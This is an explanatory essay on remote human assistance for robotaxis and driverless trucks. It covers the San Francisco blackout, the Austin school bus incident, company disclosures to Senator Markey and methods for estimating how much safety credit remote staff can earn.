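The report made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three concerned existing designs. The FAA should make Boeing reconsider its 737 MAX assessments to account for every alert that a failure could trigger, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It should require the same for all other US-certified airliners, and notify foreign regulators. Two more recommendations were to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilot response and to write those methods into FAA rules and guidance. The last two were to set standards for, and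 then require, cockpit systems that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts are active. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that there was no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

Boeing's simulator trials of an MCAS failure presented pilots with one symptom, but the real failure produced many. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by testing its assistants on one request at a time. The MCAS case offers little evidence about distance, radio links or crowded control centres, because MCAS was a single function on an aircraft with two trained pilots in the cockpit.

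### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests led to a backlog and to delays that added to congestion.

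Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises its passenger service. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

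Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. Some later accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

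A backlog can grow quickly even when requests only modestly exceed capacity. Suppose a control centre can answer 60 requests a minute but receives 75. The queue grows by 15 cars a minute, so after 20 minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays worse than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Someone may have to free one particular car before the others can move, and a queue that treats each car separately would not show this.

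The delays also affected emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a dispatcher for the city's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told a CPUC conference in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

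Waymo has since changed both its software and its operations. An internal alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. KQED reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also improved its ability to staff major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added.

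Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking should address. In May 2026 the commission's staff asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the staff could judge only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The approval therefore does not show how much the cars depend on human help.

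### Whether an overload shows unsafe driving

Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout jams looked like an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He did not blame the cars' software, but he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. On this reading, the blackout exposed a limit on staffing and planning, and is weak evidence of how well the cars drive. The cars stopped in uncertain situations, and Waymo told KQED that they crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident.

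A car can also request help without having failed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. If assistants nearly always approved the car's plan, the checks were hiding very little, and Waymo can safely cut them back. But if assistants often corrected the car, the checks were covering for a real weakness, and reducing them would mean fewer stalled cars but more wrong moves at dark junctions. Telling these cases apart requires the share of confirmations in which the assistant overruled the car, which Waymo's accounts of the blackout do not give.

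The reply is less convincing as a defence of the service as a whole. System A would have needed no staff, so a staffing limit is a weakness of B that its headline figure conceals. A car that stops in front of an ambulance can also cause harm. Smith says that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE Level 3, not Level 4. He adds that the cars could not have received remote assistance if the outage had also cut all wireless communications. That case corresponds to the last row of the table for system B.

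More staff would not solve every problem of this kind. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several robotaxis caused traffic jams during a storm. Campbell says the jams happened because the cars could not navigate flooded streets. If that is the whole explanation, faster answers from a control centre might have made little difference. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had already concluded from the blackout that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025).

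A company can measure how much its safety record depends on human help without waiting for an emergency. It could replay logged requests for help in a simulator, leave them unanswered, and count how many end in a collision or a blocked road. For system B, this would reveal most of the 8 hazards per million miles that people had been resolving. The test would still miss situations the fleet has never encountered because, as Kane and colleagues warn, even a perfect simulator doesn't identify which rare events to simulate.

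## The industry position that remote humans only advise

Robotaxi companies answer the charge of masking by saying that the vehicle drives itself at all times and can stop safely without help, and that the remote person only supplies information, which the software may reject. The companies do not put this in terms of credit, but it implies that a safety case needs to claim little or no credit for the person, which leaves critics little to subtract.

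### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles. All seven had replied by the end of March. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, advise its trucks much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Aurora also requires a truck to stay safe when nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

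Waymo gave the most detail in its letter, which says that its agents do not watch the cars. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes when it could confidently go ahead. It keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it usually settles the question before anyone replies. Waymo says that the software is responsible for avoiding collisions in real time and that the requests aren't designed to help with this. With every software release, the company checks that the cars still refuse unsafe path suggestions. It points to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

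According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some will be parked, and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. If the cars average 20 mph, each agent would cover about 17 moving cars at once, too many for anyone to supervise continuously. But the ratio does not show how much the cars depend on help, because a five-second reply can decide whether a car enters a junction.

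The other companies describe similar arrangements, with some differences in what the remote person may do:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Safeguard the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | The truck follows advice only when it finds a safe way to |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes | The software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion |
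| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | The car does not proceed if it detects an object in its path |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The software overrides input that could create a risk |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it a short distance, or drive it slowly as a last resort | The car must grant access, and it limits the speed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The car can reject advice, and pulls over if it loses a stable connection |
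| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | The car ignores guidance that conflicts with reality or is unsafe |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that says its staff may drive a car remotely. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and other options have failed, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. In its letter, Tesla also makes operators "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" when the car requests help, which is more than giving advice.

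Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

May Mobility's agents can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The software still has to validate the choice, but the vehicle would not act on it without the agent's approval.

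All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report also found that only Waymo uses staff overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences.

The connection delays the companies reported also varied, with one-way averages from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it knows of no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that delay matters much less when the vehicle drives itself.

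### The guidance behind the distinction

Aurora and Waymo both cite guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, the body behind the J3016 vocabulary. AVSC announced its best practice for remote assistance in 2023. According to Interiano, it bars remote assistants from safety-critical functions such as driving. The software is responsible for the manoeuvre and alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The guidance also covers training and responses to the events that trigger a request.

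The industry largely wrote this definition for itself. Aurora, an AVSC member, says it "led the charge" to create the definition. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme against the guidance. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, examined training and daily operations, and assessed whether the work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo reports that the auditors confirmed it was following the guidance. This is useful evidence about Waymo's procedures, but the company's description of the audit doesn't include its agents' error rate or how many bad answers its cars reject.

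In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman strongly disagrees that remote assistants have no role in safety, an idea he thinks comes from this guidance. The companies' own staffing rules partly support him. Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, and it immediately withdraws an agent's certification for a mistake. These rules may partly be meant to reassure the public, but they also suit a job in which a mistake can hurt somebody.

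### From driver to adviser in seven steps

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman tests the distinction with a thought experiment about a trolley on a public road. The trolley follows an electronic track, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights.

1. A driver on board works the accelerator and brake. The driver mistakes a red light for green and the trolley hits someone. Koopman holds the driver responsible, and would do so even if the vehicle were the driver's own car with a box attached to steer it along the track.
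2. The driver moves to a remote centre, with a video feed and realistic controls.
3. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software starts to handle the lights. The remote person watches and corrects its mistakes.
5. Engineers add a prompt. When the software is unsure about a light, it stops the trolley and displays a question: is this light green or red?
6. The person no longer watches between prompts, and connects to a trolley only when one appears. An investigation later finds that the button press is one input among many to a machine-learning system, but that training has made the trolley all but certain to move when the person presses "go".
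7. The company changes the person's title to "remote assistant" and announces that assistants do not "directly" control the trolley. The technology stays exactly the same.

Koopman sees no point in this progression where the person obviously stops being a driver, although the company eventually says they have. He concludes that a remote person is in a real sense driving if their advice is highly likely to change the vehicle's behaviour in a way that matters for safety. He argues that such a person should have a duty of care to other road users.

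This is the basis of Koopman's charge of accountability laundering. If the remote assistant is not a driver, then no person drove negligently, and a computer cannot be negligent, so nobody is held responsible when the AI system acts on the assistant's mistake. The victim can only sue over a defective product, which he considers more expensive and harder to win.

A series of small steps can make almost any boundary look arbitrary, but a defender of the industry could naturally draw one between steps 5 and 6, when the person stops watching. From then on, the person no longer has to notice dangers that the software misses and only has to answer a question correctly. That is a real change in the job and a fair reason not to call the person a driver. The answer is no less important, though, just as a pharmacist who never treats the patient can cause an overdose by telling a doctor the wrong dose.

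The defender can also point to the software's ability to reject advice. Koopman rules this out in step 6 by making the trolley almost certain to follow it. If real vehicles rejected most wrong answers, their remote assistants would have much less influence than the one in his example. A company could measure this by giving its software deliberately wrong answers in simulation and counting how many it acts on.

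Refusal probably works better against some mistakes than others. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the car requested help because it could not tell whether a light was red, it has little basis for overruling the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 answers of either kind is wrong. If the software rejects 95 per cent of wrong path suggestions, one suggestion in 20,000 causes a hazard. If it rejects only 10 per cent of wrong answers about lights, about one answer in 1,100 causes a hazard.

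In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after an incorrect remote command, a case that closely resembles Koopman's trolley. Any checks the car made of that command did not prevent it from running the light.

Philosophers describe a related wrong called agency laundering. People commit it when they have a technology take some action and let it obscure their own responsibility, so that others cannot demand an account of the bad results. Blaming a computer does not by itself count. The concept focuses on whoever deploys the technology, while Koopman starts from the operator whose mistake disappears. A company that disclosed its assistants' mistakes and answered for them would not be laundering its agency, whatever it called the assistants.

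Waymo's record on disclosure is mixed. It discloses that it uses remote agents, logs every interaction, and does not redact the narratives in the collision reports it files with the federal regulator. But when Markey asked about any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed, Waymo declined to include that information in a letter that might become public, calling it confidential business information. It sent the letter five weeks after the school bus incident in Austin. Motional told Markey that it had had no such event.

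### The Austin school bus

Waymo already had a problem with school buses before the incident of 12 January 2026. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus near children getting off. In November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested in a letter citing 19 incidents. Five of those incidents took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Carrier Management (2025).

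Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to the cars' software, and its explanation does not involve remote assistants. The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

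In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an assistant used to decide that a car could pass a bus.

The 12 January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. In daylight and on a dry road, a bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was heading east and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right while the car waited for an answer to its query. After the agent mistakenly answered "No", the Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind followed it.

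All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the incident casts doubt on this. The incident shows that the safeguard can fail, but outsiders cannot tell how often it does because Waymo has not published how many wrong answers its cars receive or reject.

The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. A delay of a fraction of a second probably wasn't the cause either, since the car and the bus were both stationary.

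Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that it was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, and the five other vehicles that passed this bus make the claim more plausible. But the claim compares the whole service with ordinary drivers, so it does not show whether the remote agent made the service safer.

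More incidents followed, including one on 25 March 2026 that is now part of the NTSB's investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). On 9 November, NHTSA announced an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

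NHTSA intends to find out what caused the incidents that followed the fix. The NTSB's preliminary account describes a remote agent's part only in the 12 January incident. If software alone caused the others, the Austin incidents are mainly evidence of weak automation, with one case of bad advice. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, though one trade magazine had blamed "human error" in a headline by March.

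### Credit that nobody states

A company may claim that its remote staff only advise. If these people add no safety, the company should be able to leave them out of its safety argument and reach the same conclusion. If the argument fails without them, the company has been taking credit for them without saying so.

In the earlier invented example, a robotaxi had 1.95 hazards per million miles with human help and 10 without it. A company that describes its staff as only advisers, but offers the 1.95 as proof of safety, is crediting them with a reduction of about 8 hazards per million miles. To claim no credit, it would have to show that 10.5 is acceptable. That figure adds the 0.5 hazards caused by bad answers to the 10, because staff who get no credit can still do harm.

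Aurora comes closest to accepting this test, because it requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds. But that requirement covers only missing answers, and the Austin car received an answer. A vehicle can be safe when nobody answers its calls and still be unsafe when somebody gives it the wrong answer, so a company that claims no credit for human fallback has to test both cases.

Some of the companies claim in the same letters that remote staff improve safety. Waymo describes requests from cars that could confidently proceed as "a helpful safety redundancy", and calls its tool for moving a car onto the shoulder "an additional safeguard". Tesla writes that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety".

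These phrases do not prove that either company's safety case depends on people. A robotaxi could meet its safety standard without remote staff, and the company could honestly claim no credit for the extra safety they add. It would then need to show what the risk is without them.

### Help that keeps the service moving

The companies' best answer to the dilemma is that remote humans mostly help vehicles make progress. Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van on a quiet street. It would wait there until the van left, but a remote assistant confirms that the van is parked and suggests a way round, which saves the passenger ten minutes. The assistant has made the trip faster but has not prevented a crash, so it is fair for the company to claim no safety credit for the call.

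Many requests seem to be of this kind. Waymo's agents check whether a car is empty or clean. In an example from Motional, an agent suggests two lane changes to get a car past a blocked pick-up area so that it does not have to wait for traffic to clear. Motional also reports that its cars have learned to handle more of these situations alone. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the cars need less help overall.

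Under the same distinction, a vehicle that stops when it loses its connection may rely on people only to continue its trip. Markey's office instead infers from the stop that the vehicle relies on people to get through dangerous or uncertain situations.

But a stopped vehicle can still be in danger, so Waymo and Tesla have ways to move one remotely. A person who gets a stranded car off a fast road reduces the risk of a collision, and a safety case that relies on this should state the credit. People can also help after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The agent did nothing to avoid the collision, but calling for help is a safety task.

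A request for help in making progress can also create a danger. The Austin car was standing still when it sent its query, so getting no answer would probably have done no worse than delay it. The answer mattered for safety because it allowed the car to move. A company that claims no safety credit for its remote staff therefore still has to report how often their answers are wrong and how many of those wrong answers its vehicles act on.

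Remote assistants also make it practical for a company to run more cautious cars. Suppose engineers program a robotaxi to wait unless it is 99 per cent sure that a bus is not loading children. With assistants, most of these waits last a few seconds. Without them, cars would block the road for minutes at a time, and the company might lower the threshold to 90 per cent to keep traffic flowing. More cars would then drive past loading buses, even if no assistant had ever prevented a collision. To show that the cars' safety does not depend on people, the company would have to assess the cars with the lower threshold it would use without assistants.

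## The case for bounded credit

Supporters of bounded credit want a safety case to count human help, within tested limits, because a pedestrian's safety depends on the whole robotaxi service, including the software, the radio link and the staff in the control centre. If a remote assistant keeps a car from passing a stopped school bus, the children are safer, even though the software alone would have made the mistake.

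A safety case that left people out would also misdescribe the service. It would count neither the hazards they remove nor the ones they cause, and it would contain no claims about staffing or error rates for the developer to support with evidence. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, argues that any control-centre function that affects safety belongs in the safety case, supported by test results and operating data.

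Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, compares a robotaxi's request for help to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher. Without help, a car in a confusing situation either freezes or guesses, and Miller thinks software that can handle everything will never arrive. Rudin and colleagues add that two companies could run identical vehicles but program one fleet to request help far more often. That fleet may be the safer one, so they advise against judging a service by how often its cars request help.

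### A critic who accepts remote help

Koopman, who accuses the industry of laundering accountability, also expects remote help to last. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he writes that companies will not eliminate human drivers completely this decade, and probably not in the next. Machine-learning systems can fail in situations that their training did not cover well enough, which engineers call edge cases. Some look ordinary to a person. The examples in his conference slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), include people dressed in yellow as well as an elephant on a city street. He considers it impractical to train a system on every edge case and concludes that remote assistants are "here to stay". Elsewhere he calls safe help with edge cases a feature, not a sign that the technology has failed.

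Koopman objects to companies that depend on help from human assistants while denying that it matters for safety. He would prefer a rule under which either the computer or a qualified human driver is fully in charge at any moment, and the manufacturer is responsible for the computer even when it accepts bad advice. A developer could follow that rule and still claim credit for its assistants.

### Five steps as tests

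Koopman lists five steps that have to work before a remote assistant can handle an edge case safely:

1. The machine recognises the edge case and reduces the immediate risk.
2. Its call for help gets through.
3. A skilled person is free to take it.
4. That person comes to understand the scene.
5. The person has the authority to act, or can reach someone who has.

A developer can turn each step into a test with a measurable pass rate. Steps 1 to 3 limit c, the share of hazards in which a person becomes involved. Steps 4 and 5 limit s, the person's success rate once involved.

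Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi recognises 95 per cent of the hazards it cannot resolve alone and calls for help with each one it recognises. If 99 per cent of those calls connect, and a skilled person is free to take 97 per cent of the ones that do, c is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.91. If that person understands 96 per cent of the scenes well enough to choose correctly, and has the authority to act in 99 per cent of those, s is about 0.95. With 10 such hazards per million miles, about 1.3 remain unresolved. If the car recognises only 70 per cent of them, c falls to 0.67 and 3.6 remain unresolved, even though s is unchanged.

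The recognition rate may be the hardest of these to measure, because a car that doesn't detect a problem logs no request for help. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to ask for help. Two companies' cars have mishandled freshly poured concrete after failing to match the markings around it to anything in their training. A developer could look for missed requests by staging edge cases on a closed course, or by having people review ordinary driving for moments when the car should have asked.

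The vehicle must also be able to wait safely for help. Rudin and colleagues report that, according to developers, vehicles are completely stopped during remote assistance. But a sudden stop could be dangerous for a truck at highway speed. Rudin and colleagues suggest that the truck could begin slowing down while it waits, and pull over if no answer arrives in time.

Recommended ways to help calls get through include using several mobile networks or a satellite backup, and sending less data when the connection is weak. The developer should measure what share of calls connect in time where the cars drive, including near large crowds, which can overload a mobile network.

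Whether a remote supervisor is free depends on how a company organises its supervisors as well as how many it has. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) compares separate teams for three counties with one team covering all three. To see why sharing can help, suppose each county has 5 supervisors and, on average, 3 cars that need one at any moment. If the requests are independent, a county has too few supervisors about 8 per cent of the time. A shared team of 15, with an average of 9 cars needing help, has too few about 2 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks when an event like the San Francisco blackout makes many cars request help at once.

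People need time to understand the scene before they take over. Koopman accepts that 10 seconds might be enough for a driver who is mentally ready to take over on an empty highway. He would allow 45 seconds or a minute if the computer requests help because everything is going wrong in front of the car. A remote person may need longer still, because video is poor at night and they can't tell where sounds come from. These are an engineer's estimates, and a developer would have to replace them with measurements.

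The assistant's authority depends largely on the interface. An assistant who can only choose between two paths that the car proposes cannot help if both are dangerous. Rudin and colleagues distinguish between approving the car's options, giving it new input, and making an unprompted request, such as telling it to stop. Credit for a hazard makes sense only if the assistant has an option that resolves it. The software can also refuse advice, which protects the public from bad answers but lowers s whenever the advice was good.

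### What each role could earn

The same person may do several jobs in a control centre, and they reduce different risks. Koopman gives each of his six human roles its own safety responsibility, from which a safety engineer could work out what credit it might earn:

| Role | Task | Possible credit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls speed or steering | None as a fallback; the safety case must assess this person's driving directly |
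| Supervisor | Watches the machine and intervenes without a request | Hazards that the person reliably notices and stops in time |
| Decision-maker | Answers a specific question from the machine | Wrong moves that the machine would have made without the answer |
| Responder | Handles open-ended trouble, such as a crash or a stranded vehicle | Further harm after the incident |
| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take on another role | No separate credit; a better chance that someone is free, which raises c |
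| Maintainer | Checks, repairs and calibrates the machine | Fewer faults, which lowers λ |

Good performance in one role is weak evidence of good performance in another. For example, a company could measure how well its staff answer questions about traffic lights and learn almost nothing about whether they would notice a car drifting towards a cyclist.

A responder may need skills that a decision-maker lacks. After a crash, a responder may have to work out whether someone is trapped under a car that has no good sensors there. Waymo gives post-collision work to a specialist team based entirely in the United States. The roughly 70 agents on duty include that team, so a safety case could not credit every agent with the ability to handle a crash. It also could not count a responder who spends 20 minutes on a collision as available to help other cars during that time.

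### Estimating human failure

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long needed to estimate how often people fail at a task. Their methods are called human reliability analysis, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) dates the first generation from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 2005, is one of the simpler methods. The analyst starts with a basic chance of failure of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a situation and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then adjusts it for eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation runs the work. For a diagnosis, a highly complex situation multiplies the chance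 of failure by 5, and barely adequate time multiplies it by 10. If the time is inadequate, the analyst treats failure as certain.

For an assistant deciding whether a bus is loading children, SPAR-H would give a failure rate of 1 per cent in ordinary conditions, so s would be 0.99. In a highly complex scene the failure rate would be 5 per cent, so s would be 0.95, the same value as in the earlier example. If the assistant also had barely enough time, the failure rate would be 50 per cent. By this estimate, a manager who shortened the time allowed for each answer could cut s from 0.95 to 0.5 without changing the staff, the screens or the car.

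SPAR-H's estimates are less precise than they look. The method was made for nuclear plants, whose trained crews follow detailed procedures, and its multipliers depend heavily on expert judgement. An analyst who rates the available time "barely adequate" instead of normal raises the estimated probability of error tenfold. Some conditions also overlap. A person who is short of time is usually under stress, so an analyst may count the same problem twice. When researchers compared such methods with the performance of real crews in a reactor simulator, the estimates varied between methods and even between teams of analysts using the same method. For a robotaxi company, SPAR-H is better suited to choosing which conditions to test than to supplying the final value of s.

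Some researchers are adapting the approach to cars. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a model of how human and technical factors together affect a takeover. The researchers tested it with 72 people in a simulator. The simulated car was at SAE Level 3, where the automation drives but a person must take over when asked. The participants were inside the car, so their results don't automatically apply to a control centre.

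An experiment from the German Aerospace Center comes closer. *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* put 47 participants in a simulator and gave them typical remote driving tasks in city traffic. The tasks varied in how much warning participants had, how complex the traffic was, and whether the video included extra visual information. Bounded credit calls for this kind of design because a developer needs to know how s changes with the time available and the difficulty of the scene, and a single average could hide a sharp drop in s when warnings are short.

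The operator's experience also matters. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyses 183 cases in which a safety driver in the vehicle took over because a remote driver had made a mistake. One manoeuvre accounted for 33 cases, and in 25 of those the remote driver had less than 200 km of experience. In another 43 cases, the remote driver was impatient with other road users or obstacles while moving at less than 12 mph near a junction. The study found that accumulated remote driving experience was decisive in reducing interventions. Remote assistants who answer questions may make different mistakes from remote drivers, but the finding is a reason not to measure s with experienced operators and then claim the same value for new ones.

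A developer also needs enough trials. It would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that assistants fail less than 5 per cent of the time. It would need about 6,000 answers without a harmful one to show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in 2,000 causes a hazard, as the earlier example assumed. Those trials would have to resemble real work, with tired staff and several cars waiting.

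### Why credit should expire

A value of s can be accurate when a company measures it and wrong a year later. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervising a road test gets harder as the automation matures, and they describe several stages. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds should not be in traffic. If the car fails fairly often but usually without harm, the supervisor is likely to stay alert, and the main worries are fatigue and choosing the wrong response.

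The danger grows when failures become infrequent, because the supervisor's attention wanders while the car still fails often enough to hurt people. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision". With further progress, failures become so rare, and the car detects them so well, that even a fairly disengaged supervisor may be enough. If the automation almost never fails, the supervisor's effectiveness becomes difficult to measure. Their curves use hypothetical data, so they show how credit could shrink but not how much it does in practice.

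They conclude that a company must revisit its safety argument as the automation improves, and will probably need to make supervision more rigorous when relaxing it seems natural. If a software release changes how often the car fails, credit for the supervisor should therefore lapse until the company has measured the supervisor's performance again.

The success rate of remote assistants can change too. Suppose they handle 900 easy requests with 99.5 per cent success and 100 hard ones with 90 per cent success. Their overall rate is 98.55 per cent. Engineers then teach the car to handle the easy cases. The assistants are as good as ever, but their success rate falls to 90 per cent because they now receive only the hard requests. A safety case that still used the old rate would overstate their success, predicting between one and two failures in 100 requests instead of 10. The service has still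 become safer, since the total number of failures has fallen from 14.5 to 10.

### Running the control centre and limiting where it can help

Although Rudin and colleagues agree with the industry that assistants do not perform the driving task, they ask companies to develop, test and operate remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. This puts the burden of proof on the company. They base their advice on visits to two control centres, their own experience, and practice in fields such as aviation and nursing. Industry partners supported their work.

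They also want each centre to define and test how many vehicles one person can support. A company could measure workload directly and find out how often people are overloaded. Or it could give each person more vehicles until failures appear and set the limit near that point. The second approach needs less measurement, but a limit chosen on a quiet day would leave little spare capacity for a storm. Rudin and colleagues call experiments on overload a priority for further research.

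Their report proposes ten measures of a centre's performance, including how long vehicles remain stopped in the road, how often they disrupt emergency responders, and how many collisions happen just after a remote assistant was involved. None directly records how often assistants give wrong answers. A company that used only these measures would learn a good deal about its service but would still lack the evidence for s and e.

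Better staffing cannot help when the connection to the remote operator fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a 2026 proposal by engineers at TU Braunschweig and the remote-driving company Vay, starts with a car that reaches a construction site its software cannot handle. A remote operator guides it through, but the connection drops halfway. The obvious backup is the car's own software, which was not designed for these conditions. Braking in a straight line is also risky, because the car behind may run into it.

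The engineers would allow remote driving or remote assistance only where the vehicle can still bring itself to a minimal risk condition without the link, if necessary using a separate system built only for that purpose. The radio link could then be subject to ordinary quality management and would not need an integrity level, which would be hard to assign because the manufacturer does not control the mobile network. The drawback is that a company could not use remote staff to take its cars everywhere the software cannot go. For bounded credit, the rule limits the damage when c suddenly falls to zero, because a lost connection leads to a planned stop.

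### A stopped car and a pedestrian one second away

Suppose a robotaxi stops 1,000 times per million miles because it cannot tell whether a school bus is loading. Without help, it would wrongly drive on in 20 of those cases. Instead, it always waits for a human assistant, who prevents 19 of the 20 mistakes. In one other case, the assistant's wrong answer sends the car past a bus when the software alone would have correctly waited. The total falls from 20 wrong moves to 2, so the developer could claim a net credit of 18, provided its tests covered this kind of question with realistic staffing and reply times.

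The credit disappears if the car would simply have stayed put without an answer, as the stopped car in Austin probably would have.

Suppose the same robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps out one second ahead, or about 13.4 metres away. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12.8 metres to stop, so it must start braking within about a twentieth of a second. The average connection delays that the companies reported to Senator Markey are all longer than that, so the video would reach the control centre too late.

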